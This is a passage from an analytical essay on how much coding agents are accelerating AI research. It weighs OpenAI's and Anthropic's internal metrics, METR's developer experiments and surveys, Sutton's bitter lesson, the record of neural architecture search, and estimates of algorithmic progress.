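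The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which they may not. Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and each project still needed code and other work in the old proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers now use more code per project, or that each line is worth less. Kwa assumes that the lines are as good and as concise as before, and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. A comment on Kwa's note raises the less impressive possibility that teams test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

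Small disagreements about $p$ can also look like large disagreements about AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress through higher staff productivity would take about ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as labor becoming about 40 times faster, and gives five times as its own guess. These estimates may not come from Amdahl's law, but if we apply it with $p$ as the share of progress that faster labor can speed up, 40 times corresponds to $p=0.51$ and five times to $p=0.63$.

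### OpenAI's success rates

The best public figures on how well agents do across different research tasks come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026. They are estimates of how often coding agents succeeded without human intervention at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need to do the tasks.

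| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered as much as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers. In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues had written that there was little data on how well AI could help monitor and troubleshoot large training runs, so the 79% figure is useful evidence. Spotting a problem is only part of the job, though, because somebody must also decide whether to stop the run.

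An AI system, not the researchers, judged whether the agents had succeeded. For its September figures, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" and excluded tasks whose true outcome was uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated method. If that method also excludes uncertain cases, the success rates mostly describe tasks with a clear result and may be too high for research where success is hard to judge.

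The rise since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose that agents' success rates stay at 70% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. If easy tasks go from 22% to 60% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. It could isolate them by giving a random sample of the March tasks to both the old and the new agents.

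Even so, researchers are evidently finding more uses for agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, 105% more. OpenAI's own costs may be quite different, and part of the increase may come from more expensive models or changes in how the agents work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, from Epoch AI, finds a similarly steep recent trend. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure how much work agents do and are only weak evidence of its quality.

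OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Taken literally, this means a team of 60 with agents is worth about as much to them as a team of 100 without. That is a factor of 1.67, which happens to equal the speedup from making half the work five times faster. But these are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and research usually speeds up by less than the growth in staff, because people duplicate work and wait for the same chips.

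### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to measure breadth more directly by estimating how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale, also from Epoch AI, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely without people. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It performed none of the measured work fully autonomously.

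A Chinese technology site, IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic reached this figure:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
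4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

The final index weights the tasks by human working time.

Claude therefore both gathered the evidence about its own role and graded it. A separate grader helps if the investigator makes a random mistake, but less if both models tend to overrate what Claude did. Staff records may also overrate it if people write down what the agent produced but not the time they spent correcting it. Anthropic could test the ratings by having people who do the work grade a random sample without seeing Claude's answers. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measures like this one.

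The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends partly on where the AL4 threshold falls. A task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it adds its full weight to the index, even if the person's work hardly changes. By August, AI was already at the "collaborates" level or higher in over 90% of the work, so many tasks may have been close to the threshold.

The 26% alone is also not enough to calculate Anthropic's speedup with the formula, because much of the speedup may come from tasks that the 26% leaves out. If the weights are shares of the original working time and the tasks that Claude leads became ten times faster, the overall speedup would be 1.31. It would be 1.81 if AI collaboration also made another 64% of the work 1.5 times faster.

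### The cost of checking

One objection to the breadth argument is that an agent that attempts everything and often fails creates work of its own. Suppose it succeeds at a fraction $q$ of its tasks, and that writing the instructions and checking the result takes a fraction $c$ of the time a person would need to do the task. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, the speedup on delegated work is

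$$s=\frac{1}{c+(1-q)}$$

Delegation saves time only if $q$ is greater than $c$. OpenAI's success rates give a rough idea of what this means in practice.

| Agent's success rate | Speedup if checking takes 10% of the original time | Speedup if checking takes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (inference code) | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks) | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| 79% (monitoring) | 3.23 | 1.96 |

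With thorough checking, delegating inference code makes the work slower. If researchers delegate half of a project's work to agents, and checking it takes 10% of the time they would need to do it themselves, a 46% success rate gives an overall speedup of 1.22. A reliable tool five times as fast would give a much larger speedup of 1.67.

These numbers are too pessimistic in one way, since a failed attempt often leaves something useful. A researcher can correct the agent instead of starting again, as OpenAI's researchers frequently do. But the formula also assumes that the person catches every failure, and a missed error can do harm that far outweighs the time saved. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and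 it revised 14 others. OpenAI had also released formal versions of many of the proofs, which computers can check, but few results in AI research come with anything comparable.

Some of OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop", and the volume of agent output makes the problem worse. More than two-thirds of the company's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, so one person may have several results to check at a time. Better automatic checking would lower $c$, which is already low for code with good tests.

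### Whether the missing steps matter most

Another objection is that the formula treats every hour of research as equally valuable. Deciding what to work on takes little time, but a bad decision wastes all the work that follows. If agents doubled the number of projects a team finished but halved the share worth finishing, the team would finish no more worthwhile projects than before. In the shadow evaluations, competent engineering didn't make up for poor research judgment.

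OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. That fraction may understate the role of planning, because an important decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. The interviews in the November report are more informative. Researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Globaia, summarizing METR's study of Anthropic, reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

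Agents are, however, improving at every step that anyone has measured repeatedly. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. Anthropic notes that success on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Judgment may be improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project is a narrower decision than choosing the project, and people's own choices may be least reliable at difficult points.

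Rising success rates would matter even more if agents worked without people checking each phase. If a project has six phases and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through all six only 26% of the time. At 95% per phase, it succeeds 74% of the time. Steady progress on single phases could therefore make automated research seem to arrive suddenly, with little warning for a forecaster who looked only at finished projects. But if the agent chooses the right thing to work on only a quarter of the time, its overall success rate is 25% even if it does the other five phases perfectly.

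## Whether the bitter lesson favours automated research

The history of AI offers one reason to expect agents to improve at every phase of research, including judgment. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods using a lot of computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

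Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat available computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding human knowledge of the problem. This works at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes theirs. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features.

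Sutton names two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Search tries many possibilities and keeps the good ones. Learning adjusts a system in response to data or the results of its own actions. The 1997 chess program was nearly all search, speech recognition improved mainly through learning, and Go needed both.

Sutton warns against building human discoveries into AI, and wants agents that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered". The warning is not absolute, since he counts modern vision networks as a success even though people designed the convolution they use.

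### Clune's version of the argument for agents

The bitter lesson seems to explain why NAS disappointed people and why agents might not. NAS searched among parts that people had chosen, so its designers had built in their own knowledge. A research agent learns from an enormous amount of data and can search over any program it can write, so on this view it is the kind of general method the lesson favours, unlike NAS.

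Clune, who later worked on The AI Scientist, made an earlier form of this argument in *AI-GAs* (2019) and cited Sutton in support. The paper contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, people discover dozens of building blocks, such as attention and normalization, and then have to combine them into one working machine. On the other route, an AI-generating algorithm learns as much as possible by itself. It would need to learn architectures, the learning algorithms that train them, and the environments in which they learn.

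Clune thought the second route was more likely to reach general intelligence first, though he was very uncertain. Darwinian evolution had already produced general intelligence from a simple process, although it used "unfathomable amounts of computation". He also saw a recurring sequence in machine learning, in which researchers first program a whole system by hand, then let a program learn how to combine hand-made parts, and finally let it learn everything.

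He cited neural architecture search (NAS) as part of his evidence that the sequence would continue. When he wrote, a network found by NAS held the record on ImageNet, which human designers had worked on intensively for years. He expected architecture search to replace hand design "in the years and decades to come", and answered the objection about cost by noting that training deep networks had also been expensive in 2010.

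Seven years later, this hasn't happened in language models. The leading ones still use the Transformer, which people designed, and searches have contributed only small components. Clune allowed decades, so his forecast may still come true. But NAS was weaker evidence for it than he suggested, because NAS belongs to the middle stage of his sequence, in which a program combines hand-made parts. AutoML-Zero came closer to the last stage, but its results were far behind those of the networks people were designing at the time.

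### Sutton's objection to language models

Language models don't fit the last stage either, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Sutton himself made this objection in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He agreed that language models use massive computation, but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. His talk earlier that year, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, also covered the shift to learning from experience.

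Part of Sutton's objection is that a language model has no goal and so cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. This applies poorly to autoresearch, where every edit leads to an experiment with a measured result. Sutton accepted in the interview that mathematics is different because a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He didn't extend this to the physical world, whose behavior a system has to learn from observation. Training a small network falls between the two, since it runs entirely on a computer but nobody can reliably predict the result without trying it.

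Sutton's point about learning is harder to answer. He said that a language model doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that models do adapt within a conversation, for example by abandoning an approach that isn't working. The 2026 autoresearch agent adapts in this way by reading its log, but it never updates its weights. Zoph and Le's 2016 controller did, so by Sutton's standard it learned from its own experiments in a way that the agent does not.

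AI companies train language models by trial and error before releasing them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs thousands of environments for this training. It also gives broad capability index scores of 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3, three OpenAI models with nearly identical pretraining loss. So trial and error can greatly improve a model that was first trained on human text.

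Patel suggested that the two approaches will fit together this way, with human text as the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that the combination isn't necessarily bad in principle, but in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become attached to the human-knowledge approach. The scores above are some evidence against him, though they can't show whether a system without human text would eventually do better.

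Even if Sutton is right, language-model agents could automate much of AI research, as forecasters predicted, before something better replaces them. Patel made a related point about Go programs. AlphaGo was already better than any human player, even though AlphaZero, which learned without human games, would beat it every time.

Starting without human knowledge is also harder in AI research than in Go. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the rules determine who won. AutoML-Zero needed thousands of trials a second to work without human designs. An agent can run far fewer if each trial trains even a small language model. Prior knowledge is more useful to a system that can run fewer experiments.

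### NAS and the limits of searching a closed space

Skeptics can also point out that NAS already combined search with a great deal of computing power. If that combination were enough, the 800 GPUs used in 2016 should have produced more than they did. The field instead advanced by making fairly plain hand-designed networks much larger.

More computation helps a search only if there is something better left to find. NAS-Bench-201 contains 15,625 designs, so once a search has tested them all, more computation cannot improve the result. In larger spaces the gains continue but shrink. If design quality is normally distributed, going from 1,000 random designs to 10,000 improves the best one by only about 0.6 standard deviations on average. When the designs are all about equally good, as in the DARTS space, that is a very small improvement in quality.

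Zoph and Le's work on language is the clearest example. Their controller could design only recurrent cells. The Transformer, published the following year, does not use recurrence, so no amount of computing would have led their search to it.

Neural architecture search (NAS) ran a general search procedure in a space that people had narrowed. Its record fits the pattern in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" more than it contradicts it, because human knowledge helped the search get good results quickly and then limited how far it could go.

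The second part of the objection is only half right, because the record doesn't show that architecture was unimportant. In the 2021 retest of Transformer variants, the Evolved Transformer lost to the standard model, even though the comparison didn't count the compute used in its search. But the standard Transformer looks "plain" only in hindsight. It was a major architectural advance, and its advantage over older networks grows with scale. So people found a better architecture for large-scale training than the searches did.

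### Whether agents improve with more compute

Agents aren't limited to a closed search space, but to be the kind of method Sutton had in mind, they must also keep improving as they get more computation. An agent can use extra computation to run more experiments, which is search, or to train a better model to run them, which is learning.

The evidence that a given agent's progress scales with its budget is fairly weak. Jeong and colleagues' model stopped improving early, the agent in Chen, Tan and colleagues' tests had no advantage over a classical optimizer late in the search, and two of Kirgis and colleagues' agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. The tasks were mostly small, but the results suggest that giving the same agent ten times the budget often yields much less than ten times the progress.

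The evidence for better models is stronger. OpenAI's success rate on the shorter research tasks doubled in seven months, although the mix of tasks may have changed. On Darcy Flow, a larger Claude model supplied an option outside the smaller model's search space, so more searching within that space could not have found it. So far, agents seem to benefit from the bitter lesson mainly through learning rather than search. The lesson therefore supports forecasts that rely on training better agents more than forecasts that rely on running millions of copies of today's agents.

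Clune argues that search might also stall because a program that always chooses whatever raises its score usually gets stuck when the goal is very ambitious. The early steps toward a breakthrough may not raise the score at all. For example, rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Autoresearch is vulnerable to this problem because it keeps only edits that help immediately. An agent with a longer memory and permission to pursue temporary failures would be less vulnerable.

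Researchers could measure separately the effects of running more experiments and of using a stronger model. They could give one model ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many experiments, then give successively stronger models a fixed number of experiments, and compare the gains per unit of compute. A third group of agents could update their weights on the results of their own experiments, as the NAS controller did. If that group improved fastest, it would support Sutton's view that current agents lack the ability to learn from experience.

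### How much of AI progress came from algorithms

A different objection to automated research starts from the premise that computation drives progress. If it does, better algorithms matter less, and so it matters less whether people or agents invent them.

This objection misreads Sutton, who argued that algorithms that keep improving with more computation beat those that don't. Somebody still has to invent the ones that do, such as the Transformer. The objection would still have some force if better algorithms had contributed little to recent progress, but most estimates of their contribution are high.

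In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less training compute each year. To get there, Ho and colleagues first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then compared capabilities with training compute to separate the effect of better software from the effect of larger training runs.

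Other estimates differ a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that fall between about threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16-fold to 60-fold by measuring how quickly later, more efficient models match earlier ones. A commenter on the MIRI piece objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. That seems a good reason not to apply the higher figures to progress at the frontier.

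To see what these rates imply, suppose that the compute in frontier training runs grows by a factor $g$ each year and that efficiency grows by a factor $e$. If the two simply multiply, the share of progress that comes from efficiency is

$$\frac{\ln e}{\ln e+\ln g}$$

| Yearly efficiency gain ($e$) | Share if training compute quadruples each year | Share if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 61% |
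| 6 | 56% | 72% |
| 16 | 67% | 80% |

The growth rates for compute are only illustrative. But even under the lowest efficiency estimate, algorithms account for a large part of progress, and their share rises when training compute grows slowly.

Anthropic's progress in 2026 may have come more from better algorithms than from more compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Companies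 usually keep such figures secret, so outsiders have little to compare them with.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because they refer to different uses of compute. 机器之心 explains that a company may not need a larger final training run but still needs a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

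How far agents could accelerate it depends on how well extra research labor makes up for limited compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor, by people or AI, and $K$ is the compute available for research. With $K$ fixed, doubling the labor makes progress 1.46 times faster, and making it ten times faster takes about 66 times the labor. If compute also grows tenfold, ten times the labor is enough. The exponents are assumptions, and Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure how well labor can replace compute was inconclusive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat algorithmic progress as partly a product of spending on compute. If they are right, some of the share that the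 table gives to algorithms really belongs to compute.

### Better data and better designs

"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates covers everything that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this progress may come from better data, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold.

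Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much newer data and newer training recipes each improved training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe, including the architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters, and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over those six years, newer data made training 12 times as efficient (about 51% a year), while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient (about 24% a year).

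Together these gains are much smaller than sixfold a year. The experiments used at most $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$, so they would miss improvements that appear only at large scale. They also left out the companies' private methods and everything after pretraining. The result is therefore better evidence about the relative contributions of data and recipes in small models than about the total gain.

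If the same balance holds at the frontier, the AutoML record is less relevant to forecasts than it first appears, because NAS and HPO worked only on the recipe, which contributed less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that people had always kept hyperparameters close to their best values, except for the scaling-rule mistake that researchers corrected in 2022. On that view, even a perfect HPO program could have improved little. Agents can also work on data, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it wrote training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. But choosing good data requires knowing what people want from a model, and Sutton expects that kind of human input to matter less over time.

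### The lesson as history and as forecast

The bitter lesson generalizes from four fields that Sutton picked with hindsight. Success in all four was easy to score, by counting won games or correctly recognized words and images. People also did the research behind the winning systems, including deciding to try deep search in chess and statistics in speech recognition. The history therefore applies most directly to verifiable tasks and only weakly to choosing research questions.

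Read this way, the lesson favours general methods within automated research. Someone choosing between a better language model and an elaborate hand-built procedure around an older one should usually prefer the better model. Gideoni and colleagues' finding that simple sampling often matched code evolution supports this. The history also makes the modest results of NAS weaker evidence against agents, because NAS had the kind of built-in limits that Sutton describes, but it doesn't show that agents will succeed where NAS didn't.

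The bitter lesson supports a forecast of automated research only if computation for research keeps growing and search and learning work on research as they did on Go. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems do the research, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

Patel's question also exposes a weakness in the forecast. Hand-crafted methods fell behind because computation became cheaper while human researchers did not. If AI systems do the research, the supply of researchers grows with computation. Having a million agents add specialized improvements would then be another way to use computing power, and methods too laborious for people might become competitive. Sutton's other reason for avoiding such methods is that the world is too complex for anyone to build in by hand. That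 would still apply, though perhaps less strongly to a million agents than to a few hundred people.

If both assumptions hold, the bitter lesson supports the forecast that systems that learn from their own experiments will eventually do much of AI research. It doesn't imply that these systems will be language models, or indicate when this will happen. Someone who applied the lesson of the 1997 chess match to Go would have been right about the method but would have waited another 20 years, so the lesson is little help in judging whether OpenAI will have its automated researcher by March 2028.

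## Who used AutoML and who uses coding agents

How machine learning experts work is more direct evidence about today's tools than the history of chess and Go programs. These experts know the work well, and AutoML and coding agents both do parts of it that they would otherwise do themselves. Uptake here covers which experts use a tool, for what share of their work, and whether they would give it up.

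### Tuning by hand around 2020

The best figures on AutoML come from a survey that Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux sent to authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. Varoquaux reports response rates of 35.6% and 48.6%. Respondents had tuned hyperparameters for the vast majority of papers with experiments, but for almost half of these they had done it by hand. For most of the rest they had used grid search, which tries every combination of a few preset values. Random search, Bayesian optimization and all other automatic methods combined accounted for less than a third.

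Grid search is automatic only in the sense that a program works through a preset list of combinations, without using earlier results to choose the next one. The grids were also very coarse, because these authors typically tuned three to five settings with fewer than 50 training runs. Trying three values for each of four settings takes $3^4=81$ runs.

Varoquaux thinks the high cost of training models probably explains these habits. That cost can explain why people made so few runs, but not why they used grid search, since Bayesian optimization is meant to reduce the number of runs needed.

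Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues looked for other reasons in *Why Do Machine Learning Practitioners Still Use Manual Tuning?* (2022). The published version of the study, by Kannengießer, Hasebrook and colleagues, draws on 20 interviews and a survey of 49 experts. Some people tuned their model by hand because it helped them understand the model better. The choice also depended on practical matters such as available computing power. The team included Frank Hutter, a leading AutoML researcher, so it had no obvious motive to understate how many people used AutoML methods.

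These samples are small and predate coding agents. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) also describes adoption by practitioners as limited. *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (2023), which analyzed 2,000 code repositories, notes that little was known about whether and how researchers tuned their models. Large companies had more computing power for automatic search and may have used such search more than conference authors did.

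### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

Coding agents have spread much further, at least in the companies that make them. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, they ran for 3.1 "agent-workdays" per human workday.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays, for each eight-hour human day. This total includes all agents running at once, including subagents that other agents start. One agent running around the clock runs for three agent-workdays a day, so one such agent per researcher would nearly produce the ratio.

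It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI's research goes 3.1 times faster. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that an agent also accumulates running time when it retries a failed step, monitors a job or explores an approach that people later discard. To get from running time to productivity, we need two more numbers. Let $r$ be the agent-hours per human hour, $w$ the hours of human work that one agent-hour replaces, and $c$ the hours a person spends supervising it. The person's output, compared with working alone, is then

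$$1+r(w-c)$$

With $r=3.1$, very different results are possible. The values of $w$ and $c$ here are invented.

| Human work replaced per agent-hour ($w$) | Supervision per agent-hour ($c$) | Output compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.85 |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.16 |
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.24 |

OpenAI has not published either number. Its count also misses some agent use and includes, as "researchers", people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The company doubts that the overall pace of progress will keep up with these measures.

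The same report also found that researchers sought less help from human experts, a measure that is harder to inflate. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. More reliable infrastructure could explain part of the decline. But the researchers had experts to ask and apparently asked an agent instead, which suggests that agents are replacing some human work as well as adding activity.

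### Use inside and outside the companies

OpenAI's own data show how unusual its staff are as users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of people who use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The figures are for June 2026, and the last column counts the tokens the two products generate.

| Group | Share of people using Codex | Codex's share of the tokens |
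|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% |
| Users with an organization's account | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Users with a personal account | Under 1% | 16.5% |

All three groups had access to similar models. Johnston and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or do paid work for it, argue that if uptake depended only on what a model can do, it would be similar wherever the model is available. OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like, their colleagues know how to get good results from it, and the company encourages them. Management expectations may matter too, in which case some of the use is not fully voluntary. So the near-universal use at OpenAI reflects conditions at the company as well as what the models can do.

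The 17.3% is a poor estimate for outside experts, though, because it covers all kinds of office workers and leaves out rival agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A survey that METR (2026) ran between February and April gives better evidence on experts. Its 349 respondents were technical workers, including 71 researchers and another 129 academics and PhD students. Half of the 349 regularly used Claude Code. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI tools may have been more willing to answer.

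Heavy use is also common outside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The 20-hour average covers only current users, so it leaves out anyone who tried the tool and stopped using it.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

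In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The share was above 80% in May and in the low single digits in February 2025, when Claude Code came out, according to The Next Web.

Investors can sue over false statements in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the company has good reason to be careful. But it is also describing its own product to people who might buy its shares, and the filing carries the standard warning that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

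Even if the figure is exactly right, it measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not who decided what the code should do. Compilers generate nearly all the machine code that computers run, but programmers still decide what it should do. Claude's share could also be high without Claude having replaced any human work. If engineers wrote as much code by hand as before and Claude wrote nine times that amount, its share would be 90%.

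The volume of code has grown sharply. The eightfold rise that Kwa analyzed was for the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, Infobae's October 2026 account of the filing gives more than 45 times the 2024 level per engineer. If the two figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Useful research is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast, since the total also includes programs that are longer than the task needs and programs that people use once and delete.

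The code share is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's engineers now mostly give instructions and review code instead of writing it, but weak evidence of how much more they achieve.

### Slower with AI, and unwilling to stop

Measuring what people achieve with AI takes an experiment. In the best-known one, run between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

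The developers believed the opposite, overestimating AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points on average. Although they were experts working on code they knew well, they could not tell whether the tool was helping them. Their error is the strongest reason not to treat use of a tool as evidence that it makes people more productive.

The result is old for this field, and METR has tried to update it with a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

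| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time makes someone about 1.22 times as fast, and a 4% cut about 1.04 times. Both intervals include no change. But METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

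An experiment can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks that AI would shorten most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would shorten three of them to 12 minutes each and the other seven by 4%. If the developer leaves the first three out of the experiment, the measured speedup is 1.04, but the true speedup over all ten tasks is 1.37.

The second experiment largely failed to measure speed, but it is some of the best available evidence of uptake, because METR does not sell a coding agent and the developers gave up paid work to keep using their agents. Around 2020, by contrast, many researchers chose to tune by hand although free software could have done it.

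The median respondent in METR's survey also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries and partly because employers, not employees, get most of the benefit. OpenAI's staff said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for the agents, but that question, about three months of access, was also hypothetical.

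### What people say they gain

METR's survey asked how much longer the same tasks would take without AI and how much more valuable the person's work had become, in the view of the person, the team or its leaders. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the wording.

AI can speed up a task greatly without helping the project much, because people use it for things that would not otherwise be worth the time. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand, even though the project hardly needed one.

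Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, since they come from different people answering different questions, but the gap is a reason for caution. METR also examined seven respondents who gave answers of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

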